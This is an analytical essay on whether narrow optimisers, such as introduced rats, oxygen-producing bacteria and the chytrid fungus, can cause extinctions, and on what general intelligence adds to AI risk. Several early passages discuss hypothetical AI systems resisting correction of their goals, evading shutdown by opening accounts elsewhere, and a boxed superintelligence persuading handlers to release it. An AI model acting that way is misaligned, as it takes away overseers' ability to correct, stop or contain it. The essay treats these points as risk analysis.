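# Can a narrow optimiser cause extinctions, and what does general intelligence add?

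## The argument and its terms

Debates about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern machines with general intelligence, the ability to learn, plan and find new ways to achieve goals across most domains, including unfamiliar ones. Some people think a machine could do vast and permanent harm without general intelligence. They point out that bacteria, which cannot think, changed the atmosphere by producing oxygen, and that whaling companies focused only on profit hunted several kinds of whale almost to extinction. They suggest that a computer program with quite limited abilities might do similar harm.

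Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Systems that lack general intelligence, or that pursue a single objective, have caused extinctions and other irreversible changes.
2. They did so because they had reach, and because their objective left out or undervalued what they destroyed.
3. A narrow AI, meaning one that works in a single domain with limited means, can have that kind of reach and that kind of objective.
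4. So a narrow AI can do the same.

The conclusion is about what can happen, and the premises don't establish how probable it is. The "or" in step 1 matters because it joins two different kinds of case. A bacterium has no general intelligence. A whaling company has a simple aim, but it employs captains and engineers who can work out where the whales have gone and build a better harpoon. If the company owed its destructiveness to those people, its history is evidence about general intelligence serving a crude aim, and only weak evidence about a program that has just the crude aim. Step 2 has a similar gap, because reach and a defective objective have to be sufficient for the damage, not merely present when it happened. If the damage also required ingenuity, a narrow AI might be unable to cause it.

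People on the other side can accept all of the history and still claim that general intelligence adds a different kind of risk, because a generally intelligent system finds means that nobody gave it and resists attempts to stop it. A trading program that loses its connection to the exchange stops trading. A generally intelligent agent with the same objective might foresee the disconnection and open an account elsewhere first. On this view, people facing a narrow system can at least notice the harm and act, but general intelligence threatens their ability to do so.

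Both sides can use the same extinctions as evidence. In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that human cognitive abilities let people outcompete other species for resources, that many extinctions followed, and that AI could likewise deprive people of what they need to survive. He attributes the extinctions to intelligence, while someone who accepts the four steps would attribute them to carelessness with wide reach.

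### Paperclips, companies and Russell's two positions

The best-known story in this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible (*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003). Its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

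Bostrom gave the paperclip example while describing superintelligence, though the goal is so silly that the story can easily pass for one about a stupid machine. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The chess program Deep Blue did not qualify because it was smart only at chess. He thought superintelligence within a single domain was worth exploring but left it aside. The reference entry *paperclip maximizer* (2022) explicitly describes the machine as an artificial general intelligence. The story therefore belongs to the rival argument, about general intelligence, and anyone who cites it for the dangers of narrow software has misread it.

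Bostrom also explained why such a machine would resist correction. An agent with a definite top goal judges every option by its current goal, so a paperclip maximiser would reject a new goal that led to fewer paperclips. He restricted the reasoning to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and doubted that people, with their competing drives, have one. The reasoning also requires a system that can foresee the effects of changing its goal, which neither a fungus nor a chess program can do.

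Other writers applied the idea to existing institutions. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), described governments and corporations as semi-autonomous constructions whose goals never exactly match their designers' intentions. In a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and said they all had the same implicit paperclip goal, revenue. He saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon, so for him the comparison replaced the worry about general intelligence. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) attributed the same view of corporations to the writer Ted Chiang. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied within weeks. It accepted that companies and future superintelligences are both non-human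 optimisers, but warned against taking the comparison too far. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do many things worse than a single person.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames both the fixed objective and the intelligence of the system pursuing it. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he told the journalist John Thornhill, in a Financial Times article that the NZ Herald also ran. He said that people gave the industry a fixed objective, profit, and that it won because it had "outwitted" everybody else, as a sort of superintelligent entity with human components. The part about the objective sounds like a case against single-objective systems in general, but Russell credits the win to intelligence. Similarly, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) holds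 that catastrophe needs only a highly competent machine and people who give it a flawed objective because they cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly.

### Definitions

An *optimiser* is a system or process that selects actions or variants by how well they score on some measure, whether or not it has a mind. A satnav, for example, compares possible routes and picks the quickest. Russell describes the algorithms behind Deep Blue as close relatives of those used in route-finding. Natural selection is also an optimiser, and Slate Star Codex describes politics as one that optimises for electability.

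The *objective* is the measure that determines which actions the system takes. For the satnav, it is travel time. A system can have an objective that nobody wrote down and that is not represented anywhere in the system. For example, bacteria that leave more descendants become more common, though bacteria have no concept of descendants.

A *proxy* is a measurable objective that stands in for what people want and captures only part of it. For example, governments use exam marks as a proxy for how well schools educate children, but a teacher who drills old exam papers for a year can raise the marks and teach very little. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use the term "proxy gaming" for cases where an AI optimises a flawed objective to an extreme degree.

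A proxy can fail by leaving out something that matters or by giving it too little weight. A satnav that minimises only travel time gives no weight to the people who live on the lane it fills with through traffic. If its makers add a small penalty for residential streets, a large enough saving in time will still outweigh it. Russell thinks writing a better objective is feasible in artificial settings such as a Go board, but very unlikely to succeed completely in the real world.

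A *narrow* optimiser works in one domain with a limited set of means. A chess program can find a forced win that its owner would miss, but it cannot order groceries. An ordinary office worker is *general* because she can learn the job in a new department and find a way round the manual where it is wrong. Russell's standard for machines is more demanding. He defines general-purpose AI as AI that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans, alone or in groups, perform well. He also rejects a single scale of machine intelligence, since a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program has the opposite strengths. Many systems are therefore broad in some respects and limited in others, so whether to call one "narrow" is often a matter of judgement.

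*Reach* is how much of the world a system's actions can affect, through numbers, machinery, money, markets or network access. The thermostat in a flat can affect only a few radiators. If the same simple rule controlled every boiler in a country, a fault in it could strain the gas supply.

An *irreversible change* is one after which nobody can feasibly restore the earlier state within a stated time. A mown lawn grows back in a fortnight, but nobody can replace a felled three-hundred-year-old oak within a lifetime. The stated time matters because some damage that looks permanent over a century heals over a million years.

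### A narrow objective and a narrow ability

"A narrow AI" can mean a system with one simple aim or a system that can do few things. A system can have either property without the other.

| | Limited abilities | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **One simple measure** | A chess program that maximises its chance of winning | A sales director who works only for this quarter's sales figure |
| **Many considerations at once** | A rota program that balances the requests of two hundred nurses | A parent planning a family's year |

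Bostrom later named the general point the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that, with some caveats, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a brilliant agent could have a trivial goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones engineers will build.

Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk at the research group AI Impacts, gives an example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that keeps a simple objective fixed and varies only the machine's ability. She starts with a thermostat. A somewhat better one has a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and a better one still controls the windows too. The only alarming machine is a far more capable one that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees.

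Grace adds that a system can bring about a result quite reliably without looking for new ways to do it. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, which tidies a house well but has no tendency to find strange new ways of doing so. Such a machine can do harm only through the actions its reflexes already cover. That gives people some protection, though how much depends on the effects of those actions.

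### Why an optimiser without reach changes nothing

A chess program running on a laptop with no network connection may examine millions of positions, but its only effects are a move on the screen and some heat. A stronger chess program on the same laptop would change nothing more. A satnav on one phone diverts one car, while the same algorithm with the same objective on ten million phones determines which streets are quiet. Its effect grows because more people have installed it, without the program becoming any cleverer.

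This kind of reach comes from others, whether customers, owners or, for a fungus, whatever carries its spores. Grace similarly argues that a person's power today depends heavily on employment, rights and relationships, and that people may choose not to grant AI systems many of these.

Bostrom doubted that withholding reach would contain a superintelligence for long. In his 2003 paper, he suggested that even a "fettered" machine, on an isolated computer with only a text interface, might persuade its handlers to let it out. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, which was thin evidence because a person played the machine. Still, this possibility is the sharpest difference between a superintelligence and a narrow optimiser. A system that understands people might use a text channel to gain much more reach, while a chess program would only use it to print moves. A narrow optimiser can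 do great damage only if somebody or something else provides the reach, so the practical question is whether they can take it away in time.

### Destroying some species and destroying humanity

"AI could cause extinctions" can mean that a system could destroy some species, or that it could destroy humanity. People often confuse these two claims, and the evidence for them is very different. One dam can wipe out a snail that lives in a single valley. Humans live on every continent, notice when they are dying in large numbers, and try to stop it. A system that killed them all directly would have to reach nearly the whole planet and keep working while people tried to shut it down.

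Hendrycks and colleagues use "existential" only for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, most obviously extinction. A narrow optimiser could do large-scale, irreversible harm that falls well short of such a catastrophe.

Grace tested the usual argument for existential risk from AI by rewriting it about corporations. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from human goals, and they can do things far beyond any individual. Grace writes that the rewritten argument points to real problems with corporations, but that people do not generally consider those problems existential threats. Perhaps corporations are safer because they consist of people who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, she replies, the argument about AI has to mention those features.

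Her point also limits what the four steps can establish. Companies are among their main examples, and humanity has lived alongside companies for centuries. The claim that a single-objective system can destroy other species fits that record much better than the claim that it can destroy humanity. The record is not conclusive, since slow damage may still be under way. A system could also cause human extinction indirectly, by ruining enough of what people live on, without overpowering anyone. But the claim that such a system could cause human extinction needs evidence beyond a list of extinct species.

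### Five questions for every case

A historical case can support the argument, or count against it, only once the answers to these questions are clear:

1. What did the system optimise? The answer is the measure that in fact selected its actions, which may differ from its official purpose.
2. What did the objective leave out or undervalue?
3. What gave the system its reach? If people supplied it, they could perhaps have withheld it.
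4. How much general intelligence took part? Staff and designers count here as well as software.
5. Could anyone stop or undo the damage? A system that nobody tried to stop is weaker evidence than one that kept going while people did try.

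## How many species humans have destroyed, and how

The argument about narrow optimisers requires only that humans have caused extinctions, but people who make it often claim that humans have already caused mass extinctions. Palaeontologists usually count five mass extinctions in the past 540 million years, although, according to *A Sixth Mass Extinction?*, the term has no agreed definition. A common benchmark is the loss of 75 percent of species in less than two million years. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago only just passes it, with an estimated loss of 76 percent, according to Hatfield, Allen and colleagues in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*.

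Humans have not caused a mass extinction by this 75 percent benchmark. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), who are among the researchers most worried about a sixth, write in *The Sixth Mass Extinction* that such an event "has not yet occurred", though they think it has probably started. The benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. A lower one would be easier to reach, but it would also include many past events that nobody ranks with the extinction that killed the dinosaurs.

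### Extinctions since 1500

Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 plant and animal species that went extinct over the past 500 years. Extinctions among plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) peaked about a century ago and have declined since, according to *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025, University of Arizona). Most of the lost species lived only on islands, where the usual cause was an introduced species. On continents, most of the lost species lived in fresh water, and habitat loss was the main cause.

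Since 1500, land vertebrate species confined to islands have been about ten times as likely to go extinct as other land vertebrates. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* counts 236 extinctions among island species, or 3.12 percent of them, and 72 among all the others, or 0.30 percent. Most extinct genera, which are groups of closely related species, were also confined to islands. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found 102 lost genera, 76 percent of them confined to islands. The worst decades for genus losses were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

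All these counts depend on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) catalogue of species and their risk of extinction. The IUCN declares a species extinct only after exhaustive searches, because a premature announcement could end protection for any survivors. The last reliable sighting of the Eskimo curlew, a wading bird, was in 1963, but the IUCN still listed it as critically endangered when Cowie and colleagues wrote. Because of such delays, the counts understate extinctions in recent decades.

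Wiens and Saban checked whether delay could explain the slowdown by adding 37 genera that the IUCN marks as possibly extinct. Taken alone, those genera disappeared fastest in the 1960s, but the combined peak stayed around 1900. Wiens and Saban suggest that conservation has slowed the losses of birds and mammals, and that many of the most vulnerable genera had already gone extinct. The slowdown is probably real for well-studied animals, but the Red List can't show whether it extends to the many species that nobody has assessed.

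### A high rate and a small total

Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015), in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses*, compared vertebrate extinctions with the background rate, the rate of extinction between mass extinctions. They used a deliberately high background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, taken from mammal fossils. At that rate, about nine of the 39,223 vertebrate species on the Red List would have gone extinct between 1900 and 2014. The list recorded 198 extinctions, 22 times as many. From 1500 to 2014, the extinction rate was 8 times the background rate. Including species that are possibly extinct or no longer live in the wild raises the multiples to 53 since 1900 and 15 since 1500.

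Ceballos and colleagues concluded that a sixth mass extinction was under way and that losses were speeding up. Their figures don't contradict a peak in losses around 1900, because they treat 1900 to 2014 as a single period, which is too long to show one. They do have evidence that amphibian losses have sped up recently. More than 100 amphibian species have probably vanished since 1980, partly because of a fungal disease.

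Vertebrates have died out far faster than the background rate, but the 198 confirmed extinctions are only about half a percent of the vertebrate species assessed. If vertebrates kept dying out at 22 times the background rate and no new species evolved, three-quarters of them would be gone in roughly 30,000 years.

A rate measured over one century also tends to look high beside a rate averaged over a million years, because extinctions tend to come in short bursts and most of the fossil record is too coarse to separate a burst from the quiet millennia around it. Wiens and Saban favour comparing the share of species lost instead. On that measure recent losses are low, at under 2 percent of bird and mammal genera and under half a percent of assessed genera in most other large groups.

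### Species missing from the Red List

Most animals are invertebrates, and the IUCN had assessed only 1.6 percent of known invertebrate species when Cowie and colleagues wrote. They objected to the common practice of measuring extinctions against all known species, including those not assessed. The IUCN's Red List recorded 63 insect species as extinct, which is 0.006 percent of the 1.05 million known insect species but 0.9 percent of those assessed with enough data to reach a verdict.

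Cowie and colleagues preferred to work from land snails, which leave shells behind. On Rurutu, an island in French Polynesia, searchers looking for 19 native species from one snail family found only empty shells. Specialists had also judged the fate of 200 land snail species picked at random from around the world, and their answers implied that 10 to 17 percent of all land snail species may have died out. Cowie and colleagues then assumed that other non-marine species had fared as badly, that non-marine species make up three-quarters of all species, and that marine losses were negligible. Three-quarters of 10 to 17 percent is about 7.5 to 13 percent of all known species, or 150,000 to 260,000 extinctions since 1500, compared with the 882 on the Red List.

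They call the step from snails to everything else bold, and I agree. Snails can't easily move from one valley to another, and they concede that butterflies and dragonflies seem to have suffered less than other insects, perhaps because those insects travel. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* notes that the upper estimate could be too high. The Red List may also exaggerate the losses in some insect groups, because assessors seem to have sought out extinct species. In one family of water beetles, they had assessed just 24 of about 4,000 species and listed six as extinct, one of which has since been found alive. I take the snail estimate as good evidence that the official count is far too low but weak evidence of the true number, and even 13 percent is far below 75 percent.

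The Red List also begins in 1500, after people had already caused many extinctions. Hatfield and colleagues report that nearly two-thirds of the genera of large land vertebrates had disappeared by 11,700 years ago. The timing of these losses follows the spread of humans across the continents, which strongly suggests that humans contributed, but researchers still dispute how much the climate did. The island losses are easier to attribute. About 12 percent of all bird species, some 1,300 to 1,500, have died out in the past 130,000 years, mostly on islands. In Hawaii, roughly half the bird species vanished in the 500 years before Europeans arrived. Bones can reveal losses like these, but not the loss of animals that left no remains.

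### Species at risk

The largest numbers in public debate count species that are at risk but still alive. In October 2025 the IUCN listed 48,646 species as threatened, out of 172,620 assessed. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2019 that around a million species face extinction, many within decades. It applied the share at risk in well-studied groups, about a quarter, to the estimated number of species on Earth, but used a more cautious 10 percent for insects. Scientists have not yet named most of the million species.

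Hatfield and colleagues cite 2011 calculations by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues of how long land vertebrates would take to lose 75 percent of their species. If every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that rate, it would take about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, and losses continued at that rate, it would take between 4,450 and 11,330 years. The faster scenario probably requires new threats, because the rate would have to stay high after every species now at risk had died out. None of the projections that Hatfield and colleagues reviewed reaches 75 percent under known threats.

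They conclude that the human toll, counted from prehistory, has probably passed that of most extinction events of the last 66 million years, with the possible exception of a period of global cooling 34 million years ago. So the claim that humans have already caused mass extinctions is false by the usual benchmark, especially in the plural. The weaker claim that people have caused many extinctions, some before anyone had described the species, is secure, and the first step of the argument needs only that claim. Extinction counts also miss other kinds of damage. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) stresses that ecosystems can break down as populations shrink and the same few species spread everywhere, even while outright extinctions slow down.

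### What rats and cats did on islands

Introduced species are a listed cause in 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, according to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, which ranks them ahead of hunting and farming. They have driven birds extinct mainly by preying on them. Many island birds had never met a mammal that hunts, and some couldn't fly. Rats and cats ate the adults, chicks and eggs. On Guam, a snake did much of the killing.

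Other routes to extinction were less direct. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* describes one from Hawaii, where introduced pigs changed the habitat by foraging. This let introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carried bird malaria and bird pox.

The objective here is the number of young a rat leaves, and the survival of a flightless rail doesn't count towards it. Becoming rare doesn't protect the rail much, because rats can live on seeds and insects while they destroy the last nests. A rat can learn its way round a new island, but it can't plan an invasion and doesn't set out to exterminate a bird species.

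People brought rats to East Polynesia when they settled it within the past thousand years or so, in boats that took great skill to build and navigate. This gives the argument about narrow AI some support, because it shows that a system that understands very little can destroy species if a more intelligent one carries it to them. People routinely carry software into places it could never have reached by itself. But the island birds had no defence against rats, so the case is weak evidence of what rats could do to a species that notices them and sets traps.

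People have since learned to remove the invaders from islands, which makes the islands safe for the remaining birds. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* counts 1,550 attempts on 998 islands over more than a century, 88 percent of which succeeded.

### Whether anyone can undo an extinction

Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven argue in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (2020) that the loss of species may be the most serious environmental threat to civilisation because it is irreversible. After past mass extinctions, the diversity of life took hundreds of thousands to millions of years to recover, with different species replacing those lost.

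Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, claims to have found a way round this. In April 2025 it presented three white wolf pups as the world's first "de-extinct" animals. The dire wolf, a large American predator, died out more than 10,000 years ago. Colossal's scientists read its DNA from a tooth and a skull, made 20 edits to the genome of grey wolf cells, and used dogs as surrogate mothers for the cloned embryos. The pups grew large and pale.

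Colossal's pups are not dire wolves in any ordinary sense. The company estimates that the grey wolf and dire wolf genomes are 99.5 percent identical, which leaves roughly 12 million differences in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters, and it made only 20 edits. The IUCN's specialist group on wild dogs and wolves rejected the dire wolf claim within weeks, and Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later described the pups as grey wolves with 20 edits. The company argues that an animal that looks and behaves like the lost one deserves the name. This is partly a dispute about words, but a restored species would also have to live and breed in the wild, and nobody has shown that these pups could fill the dire wolf's ecological role.

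Techniques for restoring species may well improve, and a recently extinct animal with close living relatives and well-preserved tissue would be an easier target than the dire wolf. But most of the species in this section left nothing to work from. Nobody kept cells from the vanished snails of Rurutu, and many insects probably died out before anyone described them, so no one would know what to restore. One extinction can also cause another. When people wiped out Steller's sea cow in the 18th century, a small parasitic crustacean that lived only on it died out too. Extinction is still irreversible in nearly every case, over any period that matters to people now alive.

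### Whether intelligence was the cause

Krueger's analogy between humans outcompeting other species and AI outcompeting humans fits extinctions on continents better than those on islands. On continents, where the main cause is habitat loss, "outcompete" is a fair word because people wanted the land and could clear it, and the animals couldn't stop them. On islands, rats did much of the killing, and the people who brought them usually had no conflict with the birds. Introduced predators are also far more likely than introduced competitors to drive native species extinct.

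Blake Richards and three colleagues attacked the analogy more broadly in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They argued that stories of a cleverer species eliminating a duller one misdescribe natural selection, and that an AI acting on its own couldn't cause human extinction in any of the ways that species have died out before. They are right that evolution has no general rule in favour of intelligence, as the rats show, but Krueger relies only on the one case in which a species with unusual abilities spread across the planet and many others died out. Past extinctions are also a poor guide to what a new kind of agent can do, because new causes can arise, as happened when ships began spreading rats that wiped out bird species.

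Grace's objection is harder to answer. In her essay on the case for AI risk, she argues that humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to shared and accumulated knowledge. A person alone in a forest, with no tools or teaching, poses little threat to anything. The timing of extinctions supports her argument. Human brains did not improve noticeably between 1500 and 1900, yet extinctions rose steeply because people had acquired better ships and guns and traded far more. If individual intelligence were enough, extinctions should have risen much earlier.

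Still, other animals have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little, so some mental ability must be necessary. Grace's point suggests asking how much human knowledge a machine can use. A system slightly cleverer than a person might be fairly harmless if it had no access to what people know. A language model, however, starts with a great deal of what people have written down and can use it without having helped produce it.

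The human record is ambiguous evidence about narrow optimisers, because the farmers who cleared forests, the sailors who reached Hawaii and the whaling crews were all general intelligences. When such people destroy a species, the cause might be their simple aim, their wide reach or their ingenuity, and the outcome alone isn't enough to separate them.

General intelligence has also helped to slow extinctions. Wiens gives conservation as one reason for the slowdown, and conservation depends on people who notice that a species is declining, work out why, and persuade others to pay for the remedy. The rats in Hawaii could not have done any of this, even if losing the birds had harmed them.

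## Extinction without a mind: early oxygen producers and the chytrid fungus

The rats that wiped out island birds could learn their way around a new island. Bacteria and fungi have no brains, so if they have caused extinctions, causing extinctions doesn't require thought. People usually cite the bacteria that began to fill the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, but a skin fungus that has killed frogs on several continents is much better evidence.

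### How bacteria filled the air with oxygen

Photosynthesis uses light to build living matter from carbon dioxide, and it needs a source of electrons. Early photosynthetic bacteria probably took their electrons from hydrogen and dissolved iron. Cyanobacteria take them from water, which is far more plentiful, and release oxygen as waste.

At first, almost none of this oxygen stayed in the air, because it reacted with dissolved iron, sulphide and methane. In the standard model run in Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, cyanobacteria start producing oxygen 3.5 billion years ago, but the air stays nearly free of it for another billion years. An earlier start made the delay longer, because a shortage of phosphorus early on held back growth. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great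 oxidation event*, doubt that there was a delay. They consider the evidence for earlier oxygen unreliable and think production began only when the air changed.

The date of the change itself, which geologists call the Great Oxidation Event, is well established. Sediments from before it contain grains of pyrite, a mineral that oxygen destroys, and rust-red sediments became common only afterwards. Over about 200 million years, oxygen rose from less than a millionth of its present level to between 1 and 10 percent of it, according to *Simulations of the Evolving Ozone Layer* (2026).

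### Why the change lasted

Part of the explanation is a feedback through ozone, which forms from oxygen. Without an ozone layer, ultraviolet light splits water vapour in the lower atmosphere into reactive fragments that make methane and oxygen destroy each other. Once enough oxygen builds up, ozone blocks some of the ultraviolet light. Oxygen then lasts longer in the air, so more ozone forms. In the model that Horne and colleagues used, the average lifetime of an oxygen molecule in the air increased about a thousandfold during the transition.

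Competition between bacteria may have helped too. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, modelled cyanobacteria competing with older photosynthetic bacteria that needed dissolved iron. Both needed phosphate. Oxygen from the cyanobacteria turned the iron to rust, which deprived the older bacteria of it. Whether the takeover was easy to reverse depended on three rates:

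- *a*, the production of oxygen by cyanobacteria
- *b*, the removal of oxygen by rocks and gases
- *c*, the reproduction of cyanobacteria

If *b* is greater than *c*(*a* − 1), the change is gradual, and restoring the iron supply reverses it. If *b* is smaller, the change is sudden and hard to reverse.

For example, if *a* and *c* are 10, *b* is 80 and the phosphate supply is 80, in the model's arbitrary units, the change is sudden because 80 is less than 10 × 9. The older bacteria stay dominant until the iron supply falls below 89.9. They regain dominance only if it rises above 98.8, so a modest recovery in iron is not enough.

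Sulphur in ancient rocks indicates that oxygen levels rose and fell for about 200 million years before oxygen became permanent in the atmosphere, as *A revised lower estimate of ozone columns during Earth's oxygenated history* notes. The bacteria's effect on oxygen also depended on geology. In the model of Horne and colleagues, the final rise began when the Earth's interior was releasing less of the material that consumed oxygen.

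Trost and colleagues think the oxygen then limited the cyanobacteria that produced it. Oxygen disables the enzyme they use to take nitrogen from the air, which may have kept oxygen at about 2 percent of the atmosphere, a tenth of today's share, until land plants appeared. If so, the oxygen harmed the cyanobacteria only enough to slow them down.

### Did the oxygen cause an extinction?

*The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* treats the extinction of oxygen-intolerant life as a fact and ranks it among the most disastrous biological events ever. In *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, Algeo and Shen (2023) call the evidence for a mass extinction among microbes scant, though they still think one was highly likely.

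Their inference is based mostly on chemistry. Many early enzymes relied on iron. Oxygen turns dissolved iron into an insoluble form that cells struggle to absorb, and it disables some of the enzymes directly, as *How Microbes Defend Themselves From Incoming Hydrogen Peroxide* explains. An organism with no defence against this would die wherever oxygen reached it.

Fossils can't show how many species died. Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue (2015), in *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*, note that deposits from this period are scarce and that tiny fossils preserve badly and have few identifying features. Some researchers study living microbes instead. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports that microbes in the oxygen-free part of a modern spring are much more diverse than those in its oxygen-exposed water, and infers that oxygen cut back ancient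 lineages. The inference is reasonable, but comparing two living communities doesn't show what died 2.4 billion years ago.

Many lineages may well have survived, because the deep ocean stayed free of oxygen for well over a billion years more. Some microbes that can't use oxygen can also survive long exposure to it. *Widespread deep-sea microorganisms in subseafloor geochemical cycling* describes some that may have done so in seabed mud for tens of thousands of years. So oxygen probably killed a great many microbes and drove some kinds extinct, but nobody can say whether the losses came near 75 percent of species.

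Land plants may be a better example of a mindless cause of mass extinction, because the animals that died left good fossils. Algeo and Shen attribute two of the five accepted mass extinctions, the Late Ordovician and Late Devonian, to the spread of plants on land. They argue that roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which washed into the sea and fed huge blooms of algae. The sea then lost oxygen, and the burial of so much carbon cooled the climate. This explanation isn't proven, and other researchers blame volcanic eruptions. Algeo and Shen admit that there is no clear evidence that an important new plant group appeared just before either extinction.

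### A fungus that kills frogs

Scientists can examine the bodies of frogs infected with *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, which is a chytrid, a kind of microscopic fungus. Bd grows in the skin of amphibians and causes a disease called chytridiomycosis, in which the skin hardens and peels off. Amphibians take in water and regulate their body salts through their skin, so a bad infection disrupts both and can kill them.

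*Witnessing extinction in real time* describes its author's return to a protected site in Central America in December 1996. The weather was good for frogs and the habitat was intact, but frogs were dying in the researchers' hands. Scientists later found the chytrid fungus Bd in the bodies and identified it as the same fungus that was killing frogs in Australia.

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimated that chytridiomycosis had contributed to declines in at least 501 amphibian species worldwide, about 6.5 percent of those described. They attributed one of these declines to a related fungus and the rest to Bd. They presumed 90 of the species extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. Only 60 had begun to recover.

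The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not describe the fungus until 1998. Scheele and colleagues therefore had to infer its role in many species' declines from old surveys and the opinions of people who knew the animals.

Lambert, Womack and co-authors (2020) challenged the result. Scheele's team had graded the evidence for each species, from expert opinion alone up to good sampling before and after the decline. When the critics tried to reproduce the grades from the published table, more than half changed, many dropping to expert opinion alone. They could not clearly confirm the highest grade from the cited references for over three-quarters of the 23 species that had received it. They still accepted that the disease had harmed amphibians.

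Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied the same day in *Response to Comment* and stood by the figure of 501. They said the critics had relied on four columns of the table, but the grades drew on 454 references and in some cases on expert judgement. They also defended the use of older studies that had suggested other causes. In 1989, for instance, a researcher noted that Australia's corroboree frogs were declining during a drought, and later work showed that the fungus was involved.

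That explains why the grades can't be worked out from the table alone, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check them. The total of 501 is best read as an informed judgement. Some of the species also faced habitat loss or a changing climate, so the study can claim only that the fungus contributed to all of the declines. The evidence that the fungus can destroy species is much stronger than the evidence for the exact count, because whole populations collapsed in undisturbed places where scientists found the infection.

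### Why a disease usually spares its last hosts

A disease that depends on a single host species usually fades before it kills the last host. Suppose that 10,000 frogs live around a lake and each infected frog passes the fungus to four others before it dies, and that this number is proportional to the number of frogs around it.

1. While there are 10,000 frogs, each infection leads to four more, and the outbreak grows.
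2. As frogs die, an infected frog meets fewer others. At 2,500 frogs, each infection leads to only one more.
3. Below 2,500, each infection leads to fewer than one, so the outbreak shrinks.
4. The frogs already infected may still die, but the fungus usually runs out of hosts first, and the survivors can breed.

This brake can fail even with a single host species. If all the frogs gather at one pond to breed, an infected frog may meet nearly as many others as before. A very small population can also die out through bad luck, such as a dry summer.

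Bd has two more ways to persist when it kills many of its hosts. It infects many species, some of which carry it without dying in large numbers. According to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, researchers had found Bd in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they sampled. It can also survive for a time outside a host, although drying kills it.

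With carriers nearby, the danger to a rare frog no longer falls as the frog becomes rarer. If the fungus shrinks a population of 1,000 frogs by a fifth each year, about one frog will be left after 31 years. That frog's death has very little effect on the fungus, which can still live on the carriers. Natural selection therefore only weakly favours strains of the fungus that are less deadly to the rare species.

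Bd probably came from Asia, and people helped to spread it. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* reports chytrid infections in pet-shop frogs, and an escaped pet could infect wild animals. The pet trade took the fungus to frogs that had never encountered it, much as ships took rats to island birds.

### Are these organisms optimisers?

Natural selection counts as an optimiser, with the number of descendants as its measure. It can't look ahead, but the definition doesn't require foresight.

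A single fungal cell is harder to call an optimiser, because it doesn't represent a goal or compare options. Its chemistry does what past selection shaped it to do. Strictly, the optimiser is the evolving population, and the cell is its product. If the fungus stopped evolving, it would still kill frogs. Similarly, a program may stop learning when its makers release it and still act on what it learned.

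The damage was not a goal of natural selection either. In the model of Olejarz and colleagues, oxygen helped the cyanobacteria by rusting the iron their rivals needed, but no bacterium released oxygen for that reason.

| | Oxygen producers | Chytrid fungus |
|---|---|---|
| **What was optimised?** | Number of descendants | Number of descendants |
| **What was left out?** | Effects of oxygen on other life | Survival of any one host species |
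| **What gave it reach?** | Self-replication, plus air and sea to carry the gas | Self-replication, extended by human trade |
| **How much general intelligence took part?** | None | None in the fungus; traders carried it unknowingly |
| **Could anyone stop or undo it?** | Nobody existed to try | Trade controls can slow its spread, but no treatment has proved itself in the wild |

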